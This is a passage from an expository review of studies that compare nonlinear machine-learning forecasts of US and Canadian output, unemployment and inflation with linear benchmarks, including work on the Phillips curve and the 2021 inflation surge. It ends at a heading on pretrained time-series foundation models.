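A perfect forecast has an R² of 1, and one whose squared error equals the variance has an R² of 0. A regression then estimated how much each feature raised the R², with a separate constant for every combination of month, variable and horizon to allow for some months being harder to forecast than others. If the linear model's R² is 0.30, a gain of 10 percentage points lowers the RMSE by about 7 per cent, because the MSE falls from 0.70 to 0.60 of the variance.

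The main nonlinear methods were not neural networks. One was kernel ridge regression, which forecasts from past months and gives the most influence to those that resemble the present. It measures resemblance by

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the predictors in the two months. With σ = 1, resemblance is 0.61 at a distance of 1 and only 0.01 at a distance of 3. A penalty keeps the forecast from following individual past months too closely.

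The other method was the random forest. A decision tree sorts past months into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a factor is above a certain level, and forecasts the average outcome in the matching group. The forest averages the forecasts of 500 trees, each grown on a random part of the data.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used neural networks only in a robustness check, because repeatedly choosing a new architecture over the test period would have taken too long. The networks led to similar conclusions about how nonlinearity affects forecasts at different horizons.

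### Gains by variable and horizon

Nonlinearity, which the paper's abstract calls "the true game changer for macroeconomic prediction", raised R² by as much as 23 percentage points. The effect was positive and significant at every horizon for industrial production and the interest-rate gap, and in most cases for the other three series. It generally grew with the horizon. The other treatments did little on average. Alternative penalties were mostly no better than factors, cross-validation had no significant average effect, and the unusual loss function often made forecasts worse.

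The table gives a more direct comparison, using the detailed results for individual series. It shows each model's RMSE relative to that of the linear factor regression. All these models use factors, and their settings are chosen by the same kind of cross-validation.

| Series and method | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, kernel ridge | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
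| Unemployment, random forest | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Industrial production, kernel ridge | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.05 |
| Industrial production, random forest | 1.01 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Neither method improved on the linear model at one or three months. From nine months on, the gains for unemployment were 6 to 14 per cent.

Kernel ridge has a penalty that the plain factor regression lacks, which might explain part of its gain. For unemployment, the penalty explains little. Adding a ridge penalty to the factor regression left its 12-month error almost unchanged. A ridge regression on all the common movements, rather than just the leading few, did somewhat better, but kernel ridge's RMSE was still 10 per cent lower. For industrial production, the same ridge regression came within about 1 per cent of kernel ridge at 12 months, so a better linear model could achieve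 most of the apparent gain from nonlinearity for that series.

Kernel ridge also did well when its only inputs were past values of unemployment, with a 12-month RMSE 12 per cent below that of a penalized autoregression. Stock and Watson's networks, also using only each series' past values, had been less accurate than linear models at this horizon. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues attribute the difference to regularization, which allows a flexible model to learn a curve without overfitting.

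Across all five series, nonlinearity had a larger effect in expansions than in recessions. For industrial production 12 months ahead, kernel ridge cut the RMSE by 7 per cent over the whole test period but by only 2 per cent when the month being forecast fell in a recession. For unemployment in recessions, the one-month RMSE was 33 per cent above the factor regression's for kernel ridge and 8 per cent above it for the random forest, though at 12 months both were about 10 per cent below. An unusually strong effect of tight money on output would more naturally produce the largest gains in the slumps that follow.

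Goulet Coulombe and colleagues repeated the experiment with quarterly US data, including GDP, and with monthly Canadian data. The US results were similar, but nonlinearity had a smaller effect in Canada, where Tkacz and Hu had reported their large gains.

### Uncertainty, financial stress and housing

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues then tested when nonlinearity helped by letting its effect depend on economic conditions in the month of the forecast. The first row of the table gives the effect of nonlinearity on R², in percentage points, under average conditions. The other rows show how much that effect changes when a condition is one standard deviation higher. All figures are for horizons of 9 to 24 months.

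| Condition | All models | Models with factors | Last 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average conditions | +9 | +13 | +20 |
| Macroeconomic uncertainty | +18 | +35 | +10 |
| Tightness of financial conditions | +7 | +7 | +20 |
| Growth of house prices | −10 | −12 | −1 |
| One-year interest rate | −14 | −17 | +2 |

Nonlinearity helped most when uncertainty was high, credit was tight and house prices were weak. In the last 20 years of data, financial conditions mattered most, while house prices and the interest rate had no significant effect.

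These estimates also imply that nonlinearity can make forecasts worse in calm times. For models with factors, when uncertainty is one standard deviation below average and everything else is average, nonlinearity lowers R² by about 22 percentage points (13 − 35). The exact figure depends on the effect of uncertainty being linear, but it suggests that forecasters should not expect the average gain every year.

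The size of the uncertainty effect may be misleading, because the score divides every squared error by the same variance, so the same proportional improvement raises R² more when errors are large. Suppose a nonlinear model's errors are always 10 per cent smaller than a linear model's, which makes its squared errors 19 per cent smaller. If the linear model's squared error is 0.2 times the variance in a calm month and 3 times the variance in a turbulent one, the gain in R² is about 4 percentage points in the calm month and 57 in the turbulent one.

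A second possibility is that the nonlinear methods avoid extreme forecasts. When current conditions don't resemble any past month, kernel ridge forecasts something close to the average, and a random forest can never forecast a value outside the range of its training data. Moody and colleagues' networks may have had the same advantage over a linear regression in the early 1980s. This tendency to forecast close to the average might also explain why kernel ridge did so badly at forecasting unemployment a month ahead in recessions, when conditions really were unusual and unemployment was about to rise sharply.

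If tight money explained the gains, nonlinearity should have helped more when interest rates were high, but over the full period it helped more when they were low. This does not rule out the explanation, because a nonlinear relationship can depart from a straight line at both high and low rates. The gains were larger when financial conditions were tight, but the index that measures those conditions covers credit and risk as well as interest rates. The regression only identifies when nonlinear models did better, so it cannot show whether a rise and an equal fall in financial stress have different effects.

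### Replacing the curve with a straight line

Chi and colleagues isolated nonlinearity inside a single network. Their hidden units use a function called the leaky ReLU, which is straight except for one bend at zero:

a(u) = u if u ≥ 0

a(u) = αu if u < 0

With α = 0, the unit's output is zero for every negative u. With α = 0.5, the line is half as steep below zero as above it, and with α = 1 the line is straight. Setting α to 1 therefore removes the nonlinearity but leaves the predictors, layers and training method unchanged.

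With linear activation functions, the network is equivalent to a linear regression, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Suppose one hidden unit computes 2x₁ + x₂, another computes x₁ − x₂, and the output adds half of the first to three times the second. The forecast is 4x₁ − 2.5x₂, which a regression could have produced directly. Adding more such layers multiplies the weights together again, so the forecast is still linear in the inputs.

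The layers can still matter because the penalty applies to the weights in each one. Without a hidden layer, the penalty is λ times the sum of the squared weights. With one linear hidden layer, the network can reproduce the same regression with a penalty as low as 2λ times the square root of that sum. This penalty rises more slowly as the weights grow, so the two versions may shrink the regression by different amounts even though both are linear.

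Chi and colleagues tried networks with zero, one or two hidden layers, two, four or eight units per layer, three values of α and 40 penalty strengths, and picked the combination that forecast best in the validation years. This meant they could select a nonlinear network over a linear one if nonlinearity improved those forecasts.

### Scores with and without the bend

Their forecasts were quantiles, which describe a range of possible outcomes. The 90 per cent quantile, for example, is the level that the outcome should stay below 90 per cent of the time. For a quantile τ, the score is the pinball loss:

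τ × (actual − forecast) if the actual value is higher

(1 − τ) × (forecast − actual) if the actual value is lower

At τ = 0.9, a forecast one point too low adds 0.9 to the loss, and a forecast one point too high adds 0.1. The average loss is lowest when the outcome exceeds the forecast 10 per cent of the time.

The main target was the change in US unemployment over the next month. The table shows how much each version reduced the loss in 2000–2024, compared with forecasts that use only the quantiles of past changes. Each figure is for the complexity level with the lowest loss in the validation years.

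| Quantile | Network that may bend | Linear version |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| 25% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 75% | 11.8% | 12.4% |
| 90% | 25.1% | 21.5% |
| 95% | 17.4% | 28.2% |

The linear version did better at four of the five quantiles, and slightly better at the median as well. The gaps at the upper quantiles could easily be due to chance, since the individual reductions there have standard errors of 8 to 14 percentage points. But there is no sign of a general benefit from nonlinearity, and charts of the two sets of forecasts look almost identical.

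Without the regularization penalty, the network's loss at the median was 50 per cent higher than that of the forecast without predictors, and the linear version's was 13 per cent higher. With 130 predictors, even a linear model overfits, and nonlinearity made the overfitting worse. This is strong evidence that regularization is essential.

Chi and colleagues also forecast unemployment a year ahead and industrial production a month ahead. They published charts of these forecasts but no accuracy scores. The nonlinear and linear networks again gave nearly the same forecasts in both cases, so their accuracy must have been similar.

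### Asymmetric risk without an asymmetric response

In these forecasts, the upper quantiles of unemployment varied a lot over time, while the lower ones stayed fairly flat. The risk of a sharp rise in unemployment therefore changed much more than the chance of a sharp fall. Chi and colleagues describe this as a business cycle asymmetry. The linear version also reproduces it, so a nonlinear model is not needed to capture it.

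It can do so because each quantile has its own weights. In the invented example below, the only predictor is an index of financial stress, measured in standard deviations from its average. The entries are changes in the unemployment rate, in percentage points.

| Financial stress | 5% quantile | Median | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.30 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| 0 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| +1 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

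The two outer quantiles are equally far from the median when stress is low, but when stress is high the upper one is 0.55 points away and the lower one only 0.35, so the risk becomes lopsided. Each quantile is still a linear function of stress. For example, a one-point rise in stress adds 0.20 to the 95 per cent quantile, and a one-point fall subtracts 0.20.

Asymmetric risk of this kind gives a neural network no advantage in RMSE. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, which is the average of all the quantiles. If every quantile is a linear function of financial stress, the mean is too. Evidence that the risk of recession varies more than the chance of a boom does not support Friedman's claim, which is about how output responds to policy.

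Linear quantiles cannot be exactly right everywhere, because lines with different slopes eventually cross. In the example, if stress were about 2.7 standard deviations below its average, the line for the 95 per cent quantile would fall below the line for the median, although a 95 per cent quantile can never be lower than the median. The straight lines are an approximation that works over the usual range of the data.

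### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Goulet Coulombe and colleagues | Chi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Series | Five, including unemployment and industrial production | Unemployment and industrial production |
| Horizons | 1 to 24 months | 1 month, and 12 months for unemployment |
| Test period | 1980–2017 | 2000–2024 |
| Linear benchmark | Autoregression or factor regression | The same network without the bend |
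| Nonlinear method | Mainly kernel ridge and random forests | Networks with up to two layers of eight units |
| Score | Squared error | Mainly pinball loss |

Much of the disagreement between the studies disappears when they are compared at the same horizon. At one month, kernel ridge and random forests were no better than a linear factor regression for unemployment and slightly worse for industrial production. Chi and colleagues reached the same conclusion with networks. Results still conflict for unemployment a year ahead, where kernel ridge had a 12 per cent lower RMSE than the linear model but the two versions of the network gave nearly the same forecasts.

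The choice of linear benchmark explains only a little of this, since kernel ridge still beat the better ridge regression by 10 per cent. The error measure is unlikely to explain it, because Goulet Coulombe and colleagues got similar results with absolute errors. The earlier start of their test is also an unlikely explanation, because they found a larger average effect in the last 20 years of their data. However, Chi and colleagues' test includes the pandemic, which may have disrupted relationships that the nonlinear models had learned.

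The way each model handles its predictors may matter more. Kernel ridge used a few factors and past values of the series, whereas the network had to find useful nonlinear patterns in 130 separate predictors. A curve in one or two dimensions is much easier to estimate from a few hundred months of data. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues could therefore argue that the network missed a real nonlinear relationship. Chi and colleagues describe their exercise as deliberately stylized and say it does not capture significant nonlinearities.

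Chi and colleagues reasonably reply that only their comparison changes nonlinearity alone. A random forest is nonlinear, unlike a factor regression, but it also averages 500 trees, which reduces errors even when the true relationship is linear. Kernel ridge does not average models in this way, but it pulls its forecasts back to the average in unusual conditions. The 12 per cent gain is therefore good evidence that kernel ridge is useful for forecasting unemployment a year ahead, but weaker evidence about why it works.

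### Output growth before and after the pandemic

In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe used quarterly US data to compare many of these methods with each other and with the median forecast from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The paper is named after a new method that builds a forecast from many small corrections. Each correction comes from either a small decision tree or a linear regression on one predictor, whichever does better on data left out of that step.

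The first test period runs from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019. For output, the second runs from early 2022 to early 2025, which leaves out the extreme swings of the pandemic. The table gives RMSE for GDP growth relative to a four-lag autoregression.

| Method | 1 quarter, 2007–19 | 2 quarters, 2007–19 | 4 quarters, 2007–19 | 1 quarter, 2022–25 | 2 quarters, 2022–25 | 4 quarters, 2022–25 |
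|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.89 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.21 | 0.65 |
| Kernel ridge | 0.84 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 0.67 |
| LGB+ | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 0.61 |
| Ridge regression | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Factor regression | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 1.49 | 1.38 | 1.03 |
| Professional forecasters | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.31 | 0.76 |

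Of all the methods tested, including a network trained beforehand on artificial data, only ridge regression beat the autoregression in all six cases. The neural network's RMSE was about 2 per cent lower than ridge regression's in two cases and 9 per cent lower in a third, but 11, 20 and 38 per cent higher in the other three. The network beat the factor regression in all six cases, so a researcher who had used that as the only linear benchmark could have reported gains of 7 to 42 per cent.

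From 2007 to 2019, the gains over the autoregression were small and mostly not significant. For forecasts one quarter ahead, no method's advantage was significant at the 5 per cent level in a Diebold–Mariano test.

The network's best result, a 40 per cent cut in RMSE a year ahead after the pandemic, is not statistically significant. It is based on only 13 overlapping forecasts, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic is 0.82, far below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. The network's average absolute error was only 12 per cent lower than the autoregression's, so most of the gain came from a few quarters in which the autoregression made large errors. Ridge regression, a linear model, also avoided these errors, which suggests that they had little to do with nonlinearity.

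Goulet Coulombe describes the professional forecasters as solid in both periods for everything except inflation. This is too generous for output, since after the pandemic their errors one and two quarters ahead were 20 and 31 per cent larger than the autoregression's. They did better on unemployment and industrial production, where they did not wrongly predict a recession.

That false alarm is relevant to the asymmetry explanation. After the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply in 2022, several series that had fallen before earlier recessions fell again, and most of the models forecast a slump in real activity. A network that had learned from past data that tight money is especially damaging could easily have made the same mistake. The network's forecasts of output one and two quarters ahead were worse than ridge regression's, but Goulet Coulombe did not trace its errors to particular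 predictors.

Nonlinear methods had more success with unemployment before the pandemic. From 2007 to 2019, the network's RMSE was 4 to 10 per cent below ridge regression's, and the random forest's 4 to 17 per cent below. LGB+ did best one quarter ahead, with an RMSE 33 per cent below the autoregression's. Most of that forecast came from its linear part, but past unemployment also entered through the trees. Goulet Coulombe links this to unemployment rising quickly and falling slowly. For industrial production, past values mattered almost entirely through the linear part.

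Even for unemployment, the results depend heavily on the period and the method. From 2022 to 2025, the network's RMSE was 24 to 39 per cent above ridge regression's. Kernel ridge, which had forecast monthly unemployment very well in the earlier experiment, had an RMSE about 30 per cent above the autoregression's at all three horizons from 2007 to 2019. The 2007 to 2019 comparison used quarterly data and different predictors, so both results can be correct, but a forecaster could not have relied on the earlier success.

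## Neural networks and the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022

For inflation, the best-known candidate for an asymmetric relationship is the Phillips curve, which links inflation to the amount of spare capacity in the economy. When firms compete for scarce workers, wages and prices rise faster, and when many people are out of work, they rise more slowly. A common modern version is

inflation next quarter = θ × expected inflation + γ × gap + ζ × energy prices + error

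The gap is positive when the economy is tight and negative when it is slack, and γ is the slope of the curve.

A linear Phillips curve has a constant slope, γ, whereas a convex one gets steeper as the economy tightens. With a convex curve, a tight economy therefore raises inflation more than an equally slack one lowers it. The invented curve in the table adds 0.4 × gap + 0.04 × gap² to inflation. The last column shows a straight line fitted only to the first three rows.

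| Gap | Effect on inflation, convex curve | Line fitted to gaps of −4, −2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.96 | −1.01 |
| −2 | −0.64 | −0.53 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| +2 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| +4 | 2.24 | 0.91 |

The linear model is almost right in slack years but misses by 1.3 points when the gap reaches +4. A surge that follows a long period of slack should therefore favour a nonlinear model. But a neural network can learn the steep part of the curve only if its training data include earlier booms.

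Evidence that the Phillips curve bends is mixed. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (Agyekum, 2026) reports that Hooper, Mishkin and Sufi found a steeper curve in tight labour markets when they used data for US states and cities, but much weaker evidence of any slope or bend in national data since the 1980s.

### The record before 2021

Neural networks had a modest record of forecasting inflation before the surge. Nakamura (2005), in *Inflation forecasting using a neural network*, found that a simple network forecast US inflation one and two quarters ahead better, on average, than autoregressions did. Medeiros and co-authors (2021), in *Forecasting inflation in a data-rich environment*, compared many machine learning methods and found that random forests clearly beat the usual linear benchmarks. Agyekum notes that the methods' rankings changed with the measure of inflation and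 the period.

In *Nonlinear inflation forecasting with recurrent neural networks*, Almosova and Andresen (2023) used a recurrent network, which reads the data one month at a time and carries forward a set of numbers as its memory. It updates this memory with the same weights each month, so a forecast can depend on distant events without a separate weight for every lag. Their network slightly beat autoregressions but only roughly matched a seasonal ARIMA.

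### A network arranged as a Phillips curve

An ordinary network mixes all its predictors, which makes it hard to tell why a forecast is high or low. Goulet Coulombe (2022), in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap*, built a network that keeps them apart. One part receives only the date and estimates long-run inflation. Another receives survey expectations and past prices, a third receives data on jobs, production and spending, and a fourth receives oil, gas and metal prices. The forecast is

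long-run inflation + θ(t) × expectations + γ(t) × gap + ζ(t) × commodities

where each coefficient can change slowly with the date t. The network has to construct the gap itself, from whichever activity series help to predict inflation. It has over two million weights and starts from 248 quarterly US series. To limit overfitting, Goulet Coulombe used dropout and early stopping, and averaged the forecasts of 50 networks trained on different random parts of the data.

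This equation makes it hard to tell whether the estimated Phillips curve bends. In any given quarter, inflation is a linear function of the gap, so the curve cannot be convex in the gap itself. But the network can still introduce a bend when it converts the activity data into a gap. Suppose the gap rises by 2 when unemployment falls from 5 to 4 per cent but drops by only 1 when unemployment rises from 5 to 6 per cent. The Phillips curve is then straight in the gap but convex in unemployment.

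Goulet Coulombe interprets the results as support for a highly nonlinear curve whose steep part the economy had not reached for decades. But the study has no plot of predicted inflation against unemployment, hours or job vacancies, which would have shown whether inflation responded more strongly when the labor market was tight.

A version of the network that used the Congressional Budget Office's output gap as its only measure of activity provides some indirect evidence of convexity. A linear regression on the same gap implied that slack pulled inflation down a great deal after the recessions of 1981–82 and 2008–09. The network did not produce these large negative effects, which is consistent with a convex curve, since such a curve is flat when slack is deep. However, the network's slope could also change over time, so it may have been low in those years regardless of slack. A flat response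 to slack also helps explain why inflation fell so little after 2008, but not why it rose in 2021.

### What the neural Phillips curve forecast

The test ran from 2008 to the third quarter of 2021. With 2020 excluded, the networks' errors were 10 to 25 per cent lower than those of an autoregression with four lags. The forecasts closest to theirs in accuracy came from the average inflation rate of the previous ten years, a linear Phillips curve with oil prices and survey expectations, and sometimes a random forest. Goulet Coulombe did not report significance tests for these gains.

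Leaving out 2020 matters because the networks responded to the pandemic as they would to an ordinary recession and forecast far too little inflation for the second half of that year. Goulet Coulombe defends the exclusion by pointing to an extended network that also predicts the size of its own errors. Trained on data up to 2019, it showed that the forecasts for those two quarters were extremely uncertain, so a forecaster could have known to discard them. However, the year-ahead evaluation also leaves out the first half of 2021, and with it most of the surge.

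The networks correctly forecast that inflation would rise. Trained on data up to 2019 and then given the new figures each quarter, they forecast annualized inflation above 4.5 per cent from the end of 2020. Their year-ahead forecasts put average inflation at about 4 per cent between the fourth quarter of 2020 and the third quarter of 2021, compared with 2.5 per cent from the linear Phillips curve with oil prices and expectations and less than 2 per cent from a model based on unemployment. An ordinary network with the same predictors also got the direction right in 2021, although its forecasts were erratic. The study's first draft dates from October 2021, when the surge was already under way, so the design may have benefited from some hindsight. Its forecasts do not cover 2022.

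Much of the difference came from how the models measured slack. Unemployment was still high for most of 2021, so a gap based on it was negative and pushed inflation forecasts down. The network relied very little on unemployment and GDP and more on weekly hours in manufacturing and an index of job vacancies, which reached a record in 2021.

Goulet Coulombe then removed parts of the network to see what its forecasts depended on. With unemployment as the only activity variable and far fewer price series, the network could still fit curved relationships, but activity lowered its inflation forecasts throughout the pandemic. Another test kept all the activity series but replaced the network with a linear summary of the main movement they shared. The gap measured this way stayed near or below zero in 2021. But when Goulet Coulombe weighted each series by its importance in the network, the linear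 summary also showed an increasingly tight economy.

That last result suggests that a linear model could have detected the tightness if it had given enough weight to hours and vacancies. The test is not conclusive, because Goulet Coulombe removed both the nonlinearity and the fitting to inflation. An ordinary linear summary combines the series without using inflation, whereas the network estimates its gap by fitting it to inflation. A penalized linear regression on the same series would have separated the two effects, but the study did not include one.

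The network's clearest asymmetry was in the component for expectations and past prices, not in slack. This component had high peaks but no comparable troughs. It was large in the 1970s, stayed close to zero for about three decades, and jumped in 2021. Producer prices probably contributed to the jump, since two of the most important series in this group accelerated in the third quarter of 2020 by more than at any time since 1960. Goulet Coulombe attributes the accuracy of the 2021 forecasts largely to this component and suggests that long-inactive nonlinearities became useful again.

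The linear Phillips curves also had a disadvantage unrelated to their shape. Goulet Coulombe fitted them to the latest 15 years of data, so the data used in 2021 included no inflation like that of the 1970s. The networks' training data began in 1961.

### The forecast failure of 2021

*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) examined the role of the training data more directly. All its models forecast US consumer price inflation for each month of 2021 using only data available once the December 2020 figures were out. This was harder than Goulet Coulombe's test, in which the models received new data every quarter.

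The machine learning models were three penalized linear regressions, a random forest and a neural network with three layers of 400 units. They used about 128 monthly series from the real-time version of FRED-MD. The main linear benchmark was an ARMA model of inflation with one autoregressive term and one moving-average term. The table gives the average forecast for 2021 as an annual rate.

| Method | Average for 2021 |
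|---|---|
| Actual inflation | 6.93 |
| ARMA, fitted to 1960–2020 | 3.52 |
| Model that switches between two regimes | 3.29 |
| Five machine learning models, average | 3.00 |
| Autoregression with drifting weights | 1.73 |
| ARMA, fitted to 1973–1980 | 6.19 |
| ARMA, with its errors from 1978–79 added | 6.83 |
| ARMA, weighted towards months with similar oil-price growth | 7.82 |

The machine learning models underpredicted inflation by almost 4 percentage points on average, slightly worse than the simple ARMA model. Stevanović does not report the neural network's forecast separately. For it to have been right, the other four models' forecasts would have had to average only 2.0 per cent. That is possible, but the study concludes that both linear and nonlinear methods failed. When Stevanović retrained the models during 2021, their forecasts for the next few months rose from May onwards, but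 still showed inflation returning quickly to its old level.

The three methods that came closest all drew on the 1970s. Refitting the ARMA model to 1973–1980 changed its constant from 0.49 to 0.83 and its weight on past inflation from 0.86 to 0.90. Together, these small changes raise the level to which the forecasts return from 0.49/(1 − 0.86) = 3.5 per cent to 0.83/(1 − 0.90) = 8.3 per cent. The full sample also included 1973–1980, but those years made up only 96 of its 732 months, so the calmer decades dominated the estimates.

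A researcher who knows that inflation reached 7 per cent can find an earlier period that produces such a forecast, so the choice of period could reflect hindsight. Stevanović argues that supply-chain pressure, recovering oil prices and loose policy were already reasons to look to the 1970s in December 2020, and reports making such forecasts in May 2021. Of 56 alternative windows in the 1970s and early 1980s, 34 gave forecasts between 5.5 and 8.5 per cent.

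Still, the exact figures are sensitive to the choice of forecast errors and software. Adding forecast errors from 1974 or 1975 instead of 1978–79 would have produced a forecast of falling prices. Even the 1973–1980 window gives 6.19 per cent with one estimation package and 7.69 with another. Both are far above 3.52, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figures.

Stevanović also applied the methods to 1979, using the first oil shock as the precedent. Inflation was 12.45 per cent that year. The ordinary ARMA model forecast 8.00 per cent, the version with added errors forecast 12.92, and the version refitted only to 1973–1975 forecast 9.08. Weighting by oil-price growth gave 7.71, a worse forecast than the ordinary model's, because oil prices were not yet rising fast at the end of 1978.

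Stevanović concludes that the main cause of the 2021 failure was the composition of the sample, not the wrong functional form. The two are harder to separate than this suggests, because a model that uses one set of weights in calm times and another after an oil shock is nonlinear, even if each set belongs to a linear equation. Stevanović in effect switched between the weights by hand. A network could in principle learn this switch from the data, but the training sample contained only a few oil shocks.

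Experience of the 1970s seems to have affected people's expectations too. In February 2021, Americans over 60 expected inflation of 4.0 per cent over the next year, while those under 40 expected 3.0 per cent. Stevanović also asked two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, to forecast in the role of economists with different careers. With data up to December 2020, their forecasts averaged 3.9 per cent for an economist who remembered the 1970s and 2.4 per cent for one who started work in the mid-2000s. The models' training text included accounts of the surge, so these averages are not real forecasts. The difference between them is more informative if this knowledge affected both roles equally, but mentioning the oil embargo and stagflation in one role may have prompted the models to draw on articles about 2021.

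### Canadian inflation and SHAP values

Agyekum compared six kinds of model on Canadian inflation, using only past inflation, past unemployment and, for some models, the calendar month. The models include XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and two types of recurrent network, LSTM and GRU. The data run from January 2012 to April 2026, so they contain no period of high inflation before the surge of 2021 and 2022. The forecasts start in September 2020. The table gives the RMSE in percentage points.

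| Model | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.49 | 1.09 | 1.78 | 3.32 |
| Random forest | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 1.07 |
| XGBoost | 0.92 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 0.94 |
| LSTM | 0.96 | 1.52 | 2.65 | 3.03 |
| GRU | 0.65 | 1.51 | 3.05 | 3.34 |

The recurrent networks did worse than ARIMA at horizons of one, three and six months and about as well at twelve. Agyekum blames overfitting, which is plausible because an LSTM of the size used here has about 4,500 weights and the first training sample had 104 months.

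The success of the tree methods at twelve months is harder to believe. Canadian inflation peaked above 8 per cent in 2022. The training data available a year earlier contained nothing close to that, and tree methods can hardly forecast values outside the range of that data. Yet XGBoost's errors were smaller at twelve months than at six. This could happen if the training data at each date included inflation figures from after that date, an easy mistake to make with year-ahead targets. At three months, the Diebold–Mariano test favours XGBoost even though ARIMA has the lower RMSE. The sign of the test statistic depends only on which model has the lower mean squared error, so the two results cannot come from the same forecasts.

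Agyekum used SHAP values to find the shape of the Phillips curve. These values divide a forecast among its predictors. The method adds the predictors one at a time, records how much each changes the forecast, and averages over every possible order. Suppose a model forecasts inflation of 2.0 per cent with no predictors, 3.0 with only past inflation, 1.8 with only unemployment, and 3.2 with both. Past inflation adds 1.0 if it comes first and 1.4 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1.2. Unemployment subtracts 0.2 if it comes first and adds 0.2 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is zero. The two values add up to 1.2, the difference between the forecast with both predictors and the forecast with neither.

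Plotting the SHAP value of unemployment against the unemployment rate can reveal an asymmetry in the model's forecasts. If the curve is steeper at low unemployment, the model has learned a convex Phillips curve. But SHAP values describe the model, not the economy, so the plot will also show any pattern the model has overfitted. SHAP values can hide interactions, as in the example, where unemployment gets a value of zero although adding it changes the forecast in both orders. They also cannot show whether inflation was low because unemployment was high or because of something else that happened in the same months.

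Agyekum applied the method to XGBoost, not to the recurrent networks. The resulting curve is roughly flat between 5 and 6.5 per cent unemployment, then slopes downwards, and is steepest above about 10 per cent. A convex Phillips curve should instead be steepest when unemployment is low. Agyekum points out that the steep part rests on a few months in 2020, when lockdowns both raised unemployment and depressed prices. A random forest gave a similar shape, but its training data included the same few months.

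The model is also poorly suited to interpretation, because it explains 99.9 per cent of the variation in its training data but its out-of-sample errors at the same one-month horizon were almost twice as large as ARIMA's. Last month's inflation had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.57 points, compared with about 0.05 for the most important lags of unemployment. Even a real nonlinearity in the response to unemployment would therefore have had little effect on these forecasts.

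### A neural estimate of trend inflation

Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, used a network to estimate trend inflation, the persistent part of inflation that remains after temporary price changes fade. The trend moves slowly towards a target that the network calculates from 122 monthly US indicators:

trend this month = θ × trend last month + (1 − θ) × target

In one version, Montes-Galdón trained the network to find the trend that best predicts inflation over the next year. In early 2021 this version forecast inflation of close to 4 per cent, while professional forecasters expected 2.2 per cent. Actual inflation over that year was 7.3 per cent, so the network predicted about a third of the rise that the professionals missed. The professionals anticipated the later fall sooner.

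The test re-estimated the network every month from December 2020 to November 2023. Over the whole test, the network's forecasts were more accurate than those of a random walk and a standard model of trend inflation, but only about as accurate as those of an autoregression.

Montes-Galdón also split the changes in the trend among nine groups of indicators, using the same principle as SHAP values. For eight of the nine groups, a linear function of the group's indicators left between 16 and 40 per cent of the variation in its contribution unexplained. This is good evidence that the network's response was nonlinear, though not that it was asymmetric. A linear version produced a noisier trend that followed the same path, and its out-of-sample estimates of the range of possible outcomes were less accurate.

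In one design of the network, the rise in the forward-looking trend after the pandemic was explained mostly by real activity and employment. In another, it was explained mainly by the growth of money and credit in 2020. A convex Phillips curve would fit the first explanation much better than the second, but neither design was significantly more accurate, so the forecasts alone cannot establish that tightness was the cause.

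### Curvature, slack or the 1970s

The evidence is strongest for training data as the explanation, because Stevanović changed the sample while keeping the linear equation. Refitting the ARMA model to data from 1973–1980 removed 2.7 points of its 3.4-point shortfall. Including the 1970s was not enough without giving them sufficient weight, since the machine learning models were trained on those years too.

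Better measures of slack probably helped as well. The activity component of Goulet Coulombe's network indicated a tight economy only when the inputs included hours and vacancies. With unemployment alone, it pointed the wrong way. The study does not report forecast errors for that reduced version, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Measures of slack were not essential for forecasting high inflation in 2021, because Stevanović's ARMA models forecast it without them.

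The evidence for curvature is weaker. Montes-Galdón's linear version used the same indicators as the network, so its less accurate forecast ranges are some evidence that curvature helped. But its trend followed the same path as the network's, which suggests that curvature was not essential for detecting the rise. Goulet Coulombe did not test a penalized linear model with the same predictors, and Stevanović reports only the average of the linear and nonlinear machine learning methods. The best argument for curvature is that it lets a model use data from the 1970s without a forecaster having to select them. A linear regression with fixed weights has to average over calm and inflationary years, while a network can learn a response that stays near zero for decades and becomes strong when producer prices accelerate. If this is why Goulet Coulombe's network did well, the useful curvature was in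 how inflation responds to expectations and past prices, rather than in its response to slack, which the convex Phillips curve describes.

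## Networks trained beforehand on other time series

Tkacz and Hu guessed that a network needs about 300 observations before it improves noticeably on a linear model. Forty years of quarterly data give only 160, and reaching 300 would take 75 years. Monthly data triple the number of observations but add proportionally less information, because they cover the same few recessions.

Developers try to get around this shortage with time-series foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of other series, such as electricity use, road traffic and shop sales. The trained network forecasts a new series from that series' past values. Researchers call the forecast zero-shot if they leave the network's weights unchanged, and fine-tuned if they first train it a little further on data like those they want to forecast.

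### What a network can learn from other series

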